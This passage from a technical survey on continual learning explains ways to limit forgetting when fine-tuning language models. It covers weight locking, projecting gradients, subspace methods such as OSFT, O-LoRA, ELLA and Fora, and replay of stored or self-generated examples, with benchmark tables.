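In the earlier example with four weights, locking the first leaves 40% of the total squared gradient, while locking the other three leaves 60%. A trainer can calculate this fraction for a real mask before training starts. The fraction is only a rough guide, because the gradients change during training and Adam rescales them.

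### How locking changes the ranking of methods

The best protection method can also depend on which weights are trainable. Iordache and Burceanu trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on sequences of classification tasks. They left the last one, two, three or six blocks trainable, or all eight, and compared the same methods each time. EWC and synaptic intelligence (SI) penalise changes to important weights. Learning without forgetting (LwF) uses distillation, and gradient episodic memory (GEM) corrects updates that would harm performance on stored examples. The table gives final accuracy on the object-recognition benchmark CIFAR-100, with forgetting in brackets.

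| Method | Last block trained | Last three blocks | All eight blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 52% (2) | 62% (2) | 65% (3) |
| SI | 57% (4) | 62% (14) | 63% (18) |
| GEM | 52% (15) | 57% (26) | 71% (16) |
| LwF | 62% (5) | 75% (8) | 80% (7) |

The ranking of continual-learning methods can depend on how much of the network is trainable. SI beat GEM by 5 points when only the last block was trainable, but lost to it by 8 points when the whole network was. Iordache and Burceanu compared rankings at different trainable depths across five benchmarks and 11 task orders, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The average $\tau$ was between 0.42 and 0.72, so roughly 14% to 29% of the pairs of methods switched order between depths. A later version of the paper, which included a fifth method, reported averages of 0.49 to 0.79.

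The effect of locking also depended on how hard the tasks were. On CIFAR-100, every method became more accurate when more blocks were trainable. EWC gained 13 points while its forgetting rose by only one, so most of its earlier shortfall came from failing to learn. On handwritten digits, however, EWC fell from 98% to 89% as the number of trainable blocks rose from one to all eight. Someone who tested only this easier task would have concluded that most of the network should be locked.

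These reversals may be smaller in language models. The image classifier started with random weights, so its locked blocks had never learned anything useful, whereas a pretrained language model can reuse what its locked layers have learned. Iordache and Burceanu also kept each method's settings the same at every depth, so some rankings may have changed because those settings suited some depths better than others. Even so, a trainer who changes the locked share should not assume that the same method will remain the best.

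### Sweeping the locked share

Since no single share of locked weights is safe in every case, the trainer has to find one by experiment. Before seeing any results, the trainer should decide how far scores on old tasks may fall. For example, the limit might be an average drop of one point, with no single task dropping by more than three. The tests must have enough questions to detect drops of that size.

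Next, the trainer runs a short pilot at several locked shares, including one run with no weights locked. The values should be spaced by the share of weights left free, such as 100%, 50%, 20%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%, because steps of ten percentage points would miss the region where PIECE worked. The trainer should use the same rule for choosing the weights in every run. If the method locks weights permanently, the trainer should record the total locked so far as well as the share locked for the latest task.

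The new tasks in the pilot should include at least one open-ended task similar to those the model will learn later. If the later tasks involve new facts, this one should too. Each share of locked weights needs its own search over learning rates and enough training steps for the score to level off. Otherwise, slow learning may look like an inability to learn.

The trainer then plots old-task and new-task scores against the locked share, with a separate line for each important task, and chooses the smallest locked share that keeps every old-task loss within the limit. Choosing the share with the highest old-task score would often lock more weights than necessary. If the model with the chosen share locked scores well below the unprotected model on the new task, the trainer should try another way of selecting weights or another kind of protection.

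Suppose the trainer wants general ability to stay at or above the untrained model's 52.45. In Tan and colleagues' results, unprotected training misses that target by 1.6 points, but locking 50% of the weights meets it with no loss on TRACE. Locking 70%, as they did in their main experiments, would lower the TRACE score by 3.6 points in exchange for general ability beyond the target. A straight line between the results at 0% and 50% crosses the target at about 27%, so a run at 30% would be a sensible next test. If the trainer could accept a two-point loss in general ability, no locks would be necessary.

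A short pilot can make heavy locking look safer than it is. Small LoRA matrices matched full fine-tuning at first and fell behind only as the training data grew, and the same could happen with a small set of unlocked weights. The trainer should therefore repeat the chosen setting on a larger part of the data before the main run. It also helps to test a slightly higher locked share. If new learning drops sharply there, the chosen setting is close to the limit, and a slightly different task could need more unlocked weights than the setting leaves.

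The trainer should repeat the sweep later in the sequence, perhaps after every two or three tasks and before any task of a new kind. By then, permanent locks will have accumulated, and even with new masks for each task, the model may depend on different weights. The trainer should always compare the model's score on each old task with its score just after it learned that task. If the trainer compared the model only with its previous version and allowed a one-point drop each time, the first task could lose seven points over eight tasks.

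## Restricting the direction of updates

Locking a weight blocks harmless changes to it along with harmful ones. An alternative is to leave every weight free and remove only the part of each update that would disturb an old task. In principle, this limits new learning less than locking does, but actual results depend heavily on which directions the method protects. A model can satisfy a constraint at every step and still lose nearly all its old answers.

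### Projecting the gradient

Let the columns of $U$ be unit vectors at right angles to one another, pointing along the directions that the trainer wants to protect. Projection replaces the new task's gradient $g$ with

$$g_{\text{safe}} = g - UU^\top g.$$

The entries of $U^\top g$ measure how far $g$ points along each protected direction. Multiplying by $U$ gives the part of $g$ that lies in those directions, and subtracting that part from $g$ leaves a gradient with no component in any of them.

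The two-weight model from the first section had a new-task gradient of $(1,1)$, an old-task gradient of $(1,-2)$ and a learning rate of 0.1. Protecting the old gradient's direction means setting $U = (1,-2)/\sqrt5$. Then $UU^\top g = (-0.2, 0.4)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (1.2, 0.6)$. A step against this gradient lowers the new loss by 0.18 and, to a first approximation, leaves the old loss unchanged. The new loss fell by 0.2 without protection and by 0.1 with the second weight locked.

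Projection can also find solutions that locking individual weights rules out. In the earlier example, where the old task depended only on the sum of two weights, projection prevents changes to the sum but still lets training reach $(3,-3)$, which solves both tasks. If the new task needed a different sum, the projected gradient would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Each protected direction is also unavailable to later tasks, which may need it.

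The formula removes movement along a protected direction even if it would help the old task. Gradient episodic memory avoids this by correcting an update only when it would raise the loss on the old task.

### Finding the protected directions

At the end of training on an old task, the average gradient is close to zero, so it doesn't help much in finding $U$. Orthogonal gradient descent uses the gradients of individual examples instead. Gradient projection memory, which Saha and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. If training changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, its output for an input $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$, so the output stays the same for every old input $x$ that satisfies $\Delta W x = 0$. The method collects a layer's inputs on old examples, finds their main directions and removes those directions from later gradients.

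A layer's weight gradients contain much the same information as its input activations. For a single input, the gradient of the weight matrix is a column of error signals multiplied by the row $x^\top$, so every row of the gradient is a multiple of the input. Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2026), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, consider storing directions impractical for models with billions of weights because the directions accumulate with each task.

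O-LoRA, from 2023, needs neither old examples nor stored activations. It trains a new pair of LoRA matrices for each task and treats the earlier pairs as a record of the directions that old tasks used. Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues, in *ELLA*, describe the penalty that O-LoRA adds to the loss. With LoRA's correction written as $BAx$, it is

$$\sum_{i<t}\lVert A_iA_t^\top\rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared inner products between the rows of the new matrix $A_t$ and those of each earlier one. The penalty is zero when the new rows are at right angles to all the old ones. At rank 8, eight tasks use at most 64 of a layer's 4,096 input directions, so the space itself is in no danger of filling up. But this is a penalty, so some overlap can remain, and it covers only the earlier LoRA matrices. Nothing in it protects abilities from pretraining.

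### Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning

Nayak and colleagues choose the directions from the weights themselves. Their method, orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT), starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term measures how far the input points along $v_i$, multiplies this by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and adds the result to the output along $u_i$. Before each task, OSFT locks the terms with the largest singular values and trains the rest, while keeping the trained directions at right angles to the locked ones. It repeats the decomposition for every task, so it doesn't store a growing list of directions.

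The method assumes that old inputs lie mostly along the locked directions. Nayak and colleagues checked this in one layer of IBM's Granite 8B language model. On inputs from an old task, the average responses along the first three directions were 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8, and they kept falling after that. This fits the assumption, but one layer is weak evidence that it holds elsewhere.

The share of directions that OSFT keeps in a layer is

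$$\text{kept share} = m + I\,(t-m),$$

with default values $m=0.1$ and $t=0.8$. The importance $I$ is the average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output on examples from the previous task, rescaled to average 1 over all layers. The reasoning is that a layer that changes its input little is passing on features that later layers need. A layer with an importance of 0.5 keeps 45% of its directions, and an average layer keeps 80%. Nayak and colleagues describe $t$ as an upper bound, but under their formula a layer with an importance above about 1.29 would keep everything.

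The share of directions locked also understates how much OSFT restricts training. In the implementation the OSFT paper describes, a change must avoid the locked directions on both the input and output sides. With 80% locked in a square matrix, changes can use a fifth of the input directions and a fifth of the output directions, or 4% of the matrix's dimensions. The paper's projection formula is looser because it removes only changes that involve a locked direction on both sides, which would leave 36%.

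A simpler schedule locks a share $(i-1)/n$ of the directions for task $i$ of $n$. Over eight tasks, it leaves an average of 56% of the directions free, which matches the figure Nayak and colleagues give for their TRACE runs. All directions are free for the first task but only an eighth of them for the eighth, so late tasks are most at risk of over-protection.

The table compares results on TRACE for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The full fine-tuning row comes from the TRACE matrix discussed earlier.

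| Method | Average just after learning | Final average | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 57.6 | 57.6 | – |
| Full fine-tuning, no protection | 55.9 | 48.7 | −8.3 |
| OSFT | 54.6 | 48.4 | −7.1 |
| O-LoRA | 46.7 | 41.3 | −6.2 |

OSFT's intransigence relative to separate models was 3.0 points, compared with 10.9 for O-LoRA. It forgot slightly more than O-LoRA, so its advantage came from better learning. Its advantage over unprotected full fine-tuning is doubtful, because Nayak and colleagues list that baseline at 23.0, less than half the figure in the TRACE matrix, although the BWT is the same. If the higher figure is the right comparison, OSFT forgot about a point less, learned about a point less and ended with about the same score.

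Its largest loss on any training task was in code completion, where its score fell from 60 to 48, while the unprotected model in the TRACE matrix lost about 7 points. Its score on school mathematics, which was not a training task in this form, fell from 26.1% to 7.7%. But OSFT learned well when Nayak and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 395,000 mathematics problems. It averaged 44.0% on two tests, against 43.2% for full fine-tuning and 38.7% for LoRA.

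They also varied the kept share on a sequence of classification tasks. The default settings gave a final average of 79.6%. Raising $m$ to 0.7 and $t$ to 1, which leaves nothing to train in an average layer, reduced it to 48.0%. Lowering them to 0.05 and 0.4 gave 51.5%. These averages don't separate learning from forgetting, but over-protection probably caused the first drop and forgetting the second.

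### Protecting what the model computes on old inputs

A large singular value does not reveal which task uses a direction. Suppose a layer has the weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and an old skill uses only inputs along $(0,1)$. The largest singular value belongs to $(1,0)$. Protecting that direction guards the first column and lets training change the second, which is the only one the old skill uses.

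Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, therefore choose the protected input directions from the old skill's activations, as gradient projection memory does. They run 500 to 1,000 old inputs through the model, without needing the correct answers, and take the 16 main directions of each layer's inputs as the columns of $Q$. The change to a layer is then

$$\Delta W = (I-U_1U_1^\top)\,M\,(I-QQ^\top) + U_2DV_2^\top.$$

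$M$ is a full matrix of trainable weights. The factor on its right blocks the protected input directions, and the factor on its left blocks changes to the layer's 100 main output directions. The last term lets training rescale the smaller singular directions through the diagonal matrix $D$. Leaving this term out changed the new-task scores by at most 0.2 points.

Gradient projection restricts each update step, while Fora builds the restriction into $\Delta W$, so the total change obeys it whatever the optimiser does. The protection is still partial because real inputs do not lie entirely within 16 directions.

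Zhou and Xie fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on one skill, then trained it on another while protecting the first. They tested three pairs of skills, which were translation followed by parsing sentences into logical form, translation followed by school mathematics, and mathematics followed by translation. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the reference translation, so lower is better. chrF measures how closely the model's translation matches the reference in short runs of characters, on a scale from 0 to 1.

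| Method | New: parsing | Old: translation perplexity (4.35 before) | New: mathematics | Old: translation perplexity (4.35 before) | New: translation chrF | Old: mathematics (49.7% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 99.0% | 4.74 | 46.1% | 4.40 | 0.396 | 47.4% |
| Weight-based projection | 98.9% | 4.86 | 46.5% | 4.42 | 0.395 | 47.1% |
| Distillation | 92.1% | 4.39 | 46.1% | 4.34 | 0.395 | 48.3% |
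| Fora | 98.7% | 4.39 | 46.9% | 4.35 | 0.390 | 48.8% |

Weight-based projection, which protected 100 input directions per layer, retained no more than unprotected training in any of the three settings. Replacing those directions with 16 from old activations improved retention in all three. Fora reduced new learning by 0.3 points on parsing and 0.006 chrF on translation, and did not reduce it on mathematics. Distillation kept translation about as well but lost 7 points on parsing.

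The test was mild, since the model lost only 2.3 points in mathematics even without protection. Translation perplexity varied by about 0.2 between runs. Zhou and Xie used a single small model and protected one skill at a time. Protecting several skills at once would mean combining their directions, which Zhou and Xie expect to leave less room for learning.

A LoRA version of Fora scored 94.5% on parsing, with a perplexity of 4.38. CorDA, which uses activations only to choose LoRA's starting values, did about as well, with 94.2% and the same perplexity. Much of the benefit may therefore come from identifying the directions the old skill uses, and less from blocking updates in those directions.

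### Allowing some overlap

Protection at right angles assumes that sharing a direction does harm. Das Biswas and colleagues argue that some sharing is useful, because small changes from earlier tasks often encode general patterns of language that a new task can build on. Forcing every new LoRA matrix away from all the old ones would block this forward transfer and waste capacity. Their method, ELLA, adds up the changes from earlier tasks in one matrix $W_{\text{past}}$ and penalises

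$$\lVert \Delta W_t \circ W_{\text{past}}\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. If earlier tasks changed one weight by 2 and another by 0.1, changing each by 1 now costs 4 for the first and 0.01 for the second. ELLA stores one running total instead of every old LoRA matrix, which took 4.2 megabytes in their test compared with 31.5 for O-LoRA. The total can miss a weight that mattered, though. If one task raised a weight by 1 and the next lowered it by 1, the sum is zero and the weight has no protection.

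Das Biswas and colleagues reported a final average of 79.9% on four classification tasks with T5-Large, an older language model, compared with 71.6% for O-LoRA. On TRACE, the scores were 40.0 and 23.1, respectively.

The advantage over O-LoRA disappeared in a later comparison. In *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods*, Sincari, Gheorghe and Barbalau (2026) ran both methods and plain LoRA on the same classification tasks, with five random seeds and three task orders. They used two optimisers, AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and Muon, which reshapes each update so that its singular values are nearly equal.

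| Method | AdamW: just after learning | AdamW: final average | Muon: just after learning | Muon: final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 83.1% | 75.8% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| O-LoRA | 82.3% | 81.0% | 82.4% | 80.3% |
| ELLA | 80.7% | 79.6% | 72.7% | 71.2% |

Plain LoRA with Muon matched the best protected model without using any information about the old tasks. Sincari and colleagues found that AdamW concentrated each update in one or two effective directions, while Muon spread it over about seven. Update size did not explain the difference, since Muon's updates were about as large as AdamW's for plain LoRA and twice as large for ELLA.

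ELLA with Muon is a clear case of over-protection. It forgot very little, with a BWT of −1.9, but its average score just after learning was about 10 points below plain LoRA's. ELLA was designed to leave more freedom for new learning, but it restricted learning the most with either optimiser. One explanation is that ELLA's penalty normally works by shrinking updates, but Muon fixes their size. The penalty can then only change their direction, which may make them worse for the new task.

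Sincari and colleagues tested a related model on TRACE and found that neither constraint helped with AdamW. Plain LoRA's final score was 25.9, compared with 25.0 for ELLA and 24.2 for O-LoRA. Forgetting was below one point for all three, so the constraints had almost none to prevent. Switching to Muon raised every score by 3 to 8 points, and the gains came from better learning.

Dragomir, Pintilie and colleagues (2026) suggest in *JumpLoRA* that ELLA's constraints could also use up a model's capacity over a long sequence of tasks, because every entry of $\Delta W$ stays active and each new update must satisfy all the earlier restrictions. Their alternative learns a threshold for each layer and sets smaller entries to zero, so that different tasks tend to change different weights.

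### Comparing adaptation and retention

In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning with ten methods that train few weights. They trained each model on mathematics or medicine, then tested it on that subject and on general ability, which covered following instructions, factual questions and reasoning. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Method | Mathematics | General ability afterwards | Medicine | General ability afterwards |
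|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3% | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.6% | 34.2% | 53.6% | 34.4% |
| Orthogonal fine-tuning | 46.9% | 44.4% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.5% | 39.2% | 47.9% | 36.1% |
| MiLoRA | 42.6% | 37.6% | 46.8% | 35.9% |
| PiSSA | 44.5% | 24.8% | 26.2% | 18.1% |
| KeepLoRA | 40.5% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.1% |
| VeRA | 39.4% | 47.3% | 28.5% | 47.0% |

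Orthogonal fine-tuning gave the best combinations of scores for new learning and retained general ability. It multiplies a weight matrix by a trainable rotation, which changes the weight vectors' directions but preserves their lengths and the angles between them. It doesn't need old training examples. With about 18 million trainable weights, it learned more in both subjects than rank-8 LoRA and kept more general ability. Full fine-tuning still learned the most, so orthogonal fine-tuning's intransigence was 3.7 points in mathematics and 5.0 in medicine.

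The good result depended on the size of the matrix blocks that the rotation acts on. Doubling the block size from 32 to 64 lowered general ability after mathematics training by another 8 points and did not improve the mathematics score.

Results from MiLoRA and PiSSA are relevant to OSFT's assumption. MiLoRA starts its trainable matrices from the smallest singular directions and PiSSA from the largest. PiSSA caused far more forgetting, which suggests that changing the large directions risks forgetting. But models trained with MiLoRA retained slightly less than those trained with ordinary LoRA, so starting from the small directions gave no protection.

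KeepLoRA keeps updates away from the main directions of the pretrained weights. On Qwen, it retained more than LoRA but learned less. On Llama 3.2 3B, it performed much worse, and its mathematics score fell from 27.8% before training to 15.2% afterwards. Orthogonal fine-tuning reached 30.6% in mathematics with the same general ability score as KeepLoRA, 40.7%, so KeepLoRA's restriction lowered the mathematics score by about 15 points without preserving any more general ability.

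In some cases, the kind of training mattered more than the restriction on updates. Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen on mathematics. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and orthogonal fine-tuning all reached 47–48%, and general ability rose by one to two points with each method.

Some supervised runs had also changed the model too much. In an earlier version of the work, Huang and colleagues scaled the finished rotation back to 0.4 of its strength. This raised the general-ability score after mathematics training from 44.4% to 47.5%, slightly above the original model's, and the mathematics score from 46.9% to 48.1%. Finding the best scale requires testing several values on both old and new tasks, but no further training.

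### Why constrained updates can still forget

In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether satisfying a constraint preserves old answers. They trained LoRA weights on compressed versions of three models, each with 7 billion weights, including Mistral 7B. The task was to report the sentiment of a text as a code. Before training, they chose old prompts that each model answered correctly. At each step, they projected the optimiser's update so that it would not raise the loss on a small set of old examples, called probes.

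All 8,192 projected updates satisfied the constraint within the set tolerance. Yet Mistral's accuracy on the old prompts fell from 100% to about 4%.

To explain this, Ma and colleagues split the change in the old loss into four terms. Let $L$ be the loss on the old examples that matter, $Q$ the loss on the probes, $h_t$ the probe gradient as last computed and $u_t$ the actual update. Then the total change is

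$$\sum_t\left[h_t\cdot u_t + (\nabla L-\nabla Q)\cdot u_t + (\nabla Q-h_t)\cdot u_t + r_t\right].$$

The constraint controls only the first term.

The second term is *probe mismatch*, which arises because a few probes may have a different gradient from the rest of the old task. Averaging the probes' gradients causes a similar problem. If two probes have gradients $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, their average is $(0,1)$, so an update along $(1,0)$ satisfies the constraint but raises the first probe's loss.

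The third term comes from *stale gradients*. The probe gradient changes as the weights move, but recomputing it takes time, so a trainer may reuse it for several steps. The last term, $r_t$, is the error from taking *finite steps*. A gradient describes the slope at one point, but curvature can change the slope over the length of a step.

A small example adapted from Ma and colleagues separates these last two effects. The old loss is half the squared distance from the origin, and training starts at $(1,0)$, where the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is $(1,0)$. Four steps of length 0.5 along $(0,1)$, which the constraint allows, end at $(1,2)$, where the loss is 2.5, even though every step was at right angles to the stored gradient. Recomputing the gradient before each step and moving at right angles to it removes the staleness, and the loss ends at 1.0. Covering the same distance in 40 steps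 of 0.05, still with fresh gradients, removes most of the remaining increase, and the loss ends at 0.55.

When the probes are the old task itself, Ma and colleagues prove that the loss can rise by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta r\sum_t\lVert u_t\rVert^2,$$

where $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient changes and $r$ is the number of steps between refreshes. All three results in the example reach this limit exactly.

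Even if the loss held steady, the model's answers could change, because a wrong token can become more likely than the correct one at a single position while the average loss stays flat.

### Projecting before or after the optimiser

Projecting the gradient before Adam does not ensure that the final update satisfies the constraint, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient and mixes in earlier gradients. Projecting the update after Adam does ensure this, so one might expect it to preserve more of what the model has already learned.

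Ma and colleagues found the opposite. They used 48 probes and recomputed the gradients at every step. They tried either a single constraint on the average or a separate constraint for each category of old behaviour. The table shows averages over eight runs with Mistral. The stricter test used 120 other old prompts and required the model to give the exact answer and then stop.

| Protection | Old answers | Old answers, stricter test | New task |
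|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 3.7% | 92.4% |
| One constraint, before Adam | 97.8% | 54.6% | 92.0% |
| One constraint, after Adam | 7.1% | 3.7% | 93.2% |
| Separate constraints, before Adam | 96.7% | 77.4% | 89.0% |
| Separate constraints, after Adam | 70.7% | 24.3% | 93.6% |
| 10% replay | 97.8% | 74.0% | 93.8% |

Projecting after Adam rather than before it lowered retention of old answers by 58 points, averaged over the two kinds of constraint. This may be because harmful gradients still enter Adam's running averages when projection comes afterwards, and so influence later updates. The experiment compared whole training runs and did not isolate that mechanism.

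Applying separate constraints before Adam preserved the most old-task performance on the stricter test but lowered the new-task score by 3.4 points. Replay preserved nearly as much with no loss on the new task. It did worse when the new task was extracting structured data, reducing the old-task score on the stricter test from 97.9% to 75.2%.

The runs also differed much more during training than in their final scores. With one constraint before Adam, accuracy on the old prompts fell to 29.9% after 16 of the 128 updates and was 37.0% after 64, before recovering to 97.8%. With replay, it was 91.3% and 95.1% at the same points. Stopping the constrained run early would have produced a much worse model.

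*Beyond Retention* (Meng, 2026) proposes orthogonal subspace wake-up, which finds the gradient directions for old tasks in a short trial run and projects new gradients away from them before the optimiser step. The evidence for it is weak. Meng tested one model with 1.5 billion weights and reported no repeated runs. The method's final code score was 10.57, against 10.50 with no protection, but it scored lower than no protection on the other two old tasks.

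### Protecting the wrong directions in a sequence

Ma and colleagues also trained Mistral on three tasks in turn: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews and extracting data into a fixed format. CLoRA and OPLoRA are both subspace methods. CLoRA discourages the LoRA matrices from using fixed directions, and OPLoRA keeps updates away from the main singular directions of the pretrained weights. The table shows accuracy on the old tasks just after the model learned them and at the end of the sequence, averaged over two runs.

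| Method | News topics | Film reviews | BWT | Data extraction (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.0% → 55.5% | 95.3% → 78.1% | −21.9 | 98.4% |
| EWC | 82.0% → 53.9% | 93.8% → 78.1% | −21.9 | 99.2% |
| CLoRA | 82.8% → 50.0% | 93.8% → 91.4% | −17.6 | 100% |
| OPLoRA | 85.9% → 74.2% | 93.0% → 70.3% | −17.2 | 99.2% |
| Gradient episodic memory | 82.0% → 68.8% | 95.3% → 77.3% | −15.6 | 100% |
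| 10% replay | 82.0% → 81.3% | 93.8% → 92.2% | −1.2 | 99.2% |

The two subspace methods improved BWT by only 4 to 5 points, and each did worse than no protection on one of the old tasks. Replay prevented nearly all the forgetting on both old tasks. Most of the loss was real failure on the task, since 83 of the unprotected model's 85 errors on old tasks were valid but incorrect labels.

OPLoRA's constraint kept almost all of the update out of the directions it protected. But those directions came from the pretrained weights, and the model had learned to sort news and judge reviews after pretraining, so the constraint did not cover those skills.

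New-task scores stayed near 99% for every method, so this sequence was too easy to show how much the constraints limit new learning. KeepLoRA's result on Llama shows that the loss can be large. A constraint can also restrict updates without improving retention, and checking that each update satisfies the constraint will not reveal this. Detecting it requires testing old answers during the run and comparing both old and new scores with those of an unprotected model.

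## Rehearsal, distillation and added weights

In the three-task sequence, every constraint on update directions reduced backward transfer by more than 15 points, while replay, which mixed in 10% of old examples, reduced it by only 1.2. Replay and distillation both target the model's outputs and leave every weight free to change. When weights are added instead, the trainer locks the old model and trains the new weights on the new task.

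### The replay loss

A trainer who uses replay minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}},$$

where $L_{\text{old}}$ is the loss on examples of earlier tasks and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In the earlier example where the old task depended only on the sum of two weights, locking both weights blocked a solution that served both tasks. The combined loss is zero at that solution for any $\lambda$, so gradient descent gets there without anyone choosing weights to protect.

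If the old and new tasks need different values of the same weight, replay can only find a value in between. For example, with an old loss of $\tfrac12w^2$, replay stops the weight partway to its new target, exactly as an elastic weight consolidation penalty of the same strength would.

Many trainers set the share of old examples instead of $\lambda$. If a share $\rho$ of the training examples is old, the loss is $(1-\rho)L_{\text{new}}+\rho L_{\text{old}}$, which gives the same balance as $\lambda=\rho/(1-\rho)$. A 10% share corresponds to $\lambda\approx0.11$, and a 50% share to $\lambda=1$.

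### Stored and self-generated examples

Trainers often lack the old data. Pretraining text is vast and usually proprietary, and a company may have had to delete its meeting transcripts. But a language model can generate substitutes for the missing data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 million weights to add numbers, then reverse digits, then sort digits, and then add modulo 1,000. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed without these examples but was fully preserved with them.

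They also taught Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, from about 200,000 examples. To obtain general text for replay, they prompted the model with only the marker that begins a sequence, and it produced the openings of medical papers, essays and Python programs. They compared this text with public pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3, and tried two replay losses. One was the ordinary next-token loss. The other was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models' predictions for each token:

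$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}) = \sum_w p_{\text{old}}(w)\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(w)}{p_{\text{new}}(w)}.$$

Replaying either kind of text with the KL loss almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Replaying OLMo's data with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss made the model learn another unfamiliar distribution, while the KL loss only penalises changes in the model's predictions.

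On self-generated text, the two losses have the same gradient on average, but the KL gradient is less noisy. If the old model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the next-token loss pushes the new model towards whichever token was sampled, while the KL loss has no gradient as long as the new model still predicts 0.7 and 0.3. The KL gradient is therefore zero when training begins, so even the strength of 10 that Marek and colleagues used in some runs does not oppose the first steps.

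Self-generated replay does not remove every privacy concern, because a model can reproduce passages it has memorised. A company required to erase its transcripts would also have to check the generated text.

Another option is to keep old prompts but not their answers. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the latest model answers the old prompts, a scorer ranks the answers, and the best ones join the next task's training data. This needs a reliable scorer, which is easier to build for multiple-choice questions than for summaries. Keeping only successes also has a drawback, which *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes for forgetting within a single reinforcement learning run. Most successes come from prompts the model already handles reliably, so that paper's method prioritizes prompts with low success rates.

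### Which tasks to rehearse

Replay on TRACE preserved performance on the training tasks, but performance on school mathematics collapsed. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) examined whether choosing better rehearsal tasks protects abilities outside the replay set. Their Task Bank describes four tasks: general knowledge, sentence completion, school mathematics and yes-or-no questions about a passage. In the main experiments, a frozen copy of the model used these descriptions to write new questions and answers for each task. Automatic checks covered the format but not whether the answers were right.

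Four other tests were not used to write or choose the replay examples. The table shows Qwen3 4B's scores on them, in per cent, before and after it learned C-STANCE, the TRACE task on Chinese social media posts. Scores after training are averages over five runs.

| Test | Before | No replay | One old task, replayed | Four tasks, stored examples | Four tasks, self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
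| C-STANCE (new task) | 52.4 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Science questions | 87.7 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 88.1 | 88.0 |
| Pronoun resolution | 60.9 | 55.4 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| Physical common sense | 83.6 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 32.0 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.5 | 35.1 |

Replaying four tasks prevented the losses on all four held-out tests at no cost to the new task. Replaying one task barely helped.

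The pattern was similar when the new task was medical exam questions. Without replay, models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights lost an average of 6.0, 4.4 and 3.5 points, respectively, on the held-out tests. Replaying stored examples reduced the losses to between 1.2 and 2.0 points, and replaying self-generated ones produced small gains. A model's own answers already have high probability under that model, which may be why training on them disturbed it less than training on stored answers.

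All these tests require a choice among options or a short number, so they don't show whether this kind of replay would preserve the ability to summarise or program. The arithmetic test is also doubtful, because the 4-billion-weight model scored 32% on it before training, while a 1.7-billion-weight model scored 78% in another part of the study. The score probably depends a lot on answer format.

Cho and colleagues then split the bank into two pairs of tasks. They measured retention as the share of initially correct answers that were still correct after training on the medical questions. With all four tasks, retention on the held-out tests was 88.7%, 93.3% and 96.0% for the three model sizes, 3.0 to 4.4 points higher than with the better pair. Gains on the medical questions were 0.3 to 0.6 points smaller than without replay.

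In another test, the models chose which two of the four tasks to rehearse. When the 4-billion-weight model saw a description and examples of the new task, its choice gave 95.7% retention, compared with 92.9% for random pairs and 93.4% when it saw only the bank. New learning was about the same as with random pairs. The smaller models chose no better than chance.

Average accuracy would have hidden some of the losses. In one experiment without replay, the average held-out score rose by 0.05 points, but 3.56% of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. On a 512-question test, a 3.56% loss is about 18 answers. Some of these may have been near-ties between two options rather than lost knowledge, but a trainer who needs to preserve particular answers has to compare them one by one before and after training.

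Two pilots went less well. In the first, the model proposed its own additions to the bank, and its score fell by 4.5 points on the medical questions it was supposed to be learning and by an average of 17.9 points on the held-out tests. Most of the held-out drop came from arithmetic, where the number of responses without a readable answer rose from 92 to 303 out of 512. In the second, a small model learned the medical questions and then C-STANCE. Adding the medical task to the bank before training on C-STANCE reduced the largest held-out drop from 12.7 to 3.7 points but increased the largest drop on a rehearsed task from 5.5 to 9.8. Each pilot used one random seed, and the first had no fixed bank for comparison.

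### When replay slows new learning

If the number of training examples is fixed, every replayed example replaces a new one. Cho and colleagues tested this by using replay for 59 of 256 examples while Qwen3 4B learned the medical questions. The gain on the new task was 1.17 points without replay, 0.98 with stored examples and 0.49 when the model answered stored questions itself. The largest drop in held-out performance shrank from 1.56 points without replay to 0.88 with stored examples and 0.68 with the model's own answers. The direction of these results makes sense, but the evidence is thin, because the new-task gains amount to about six, five and two or three questions on a 512-question test, averaged over two runs.

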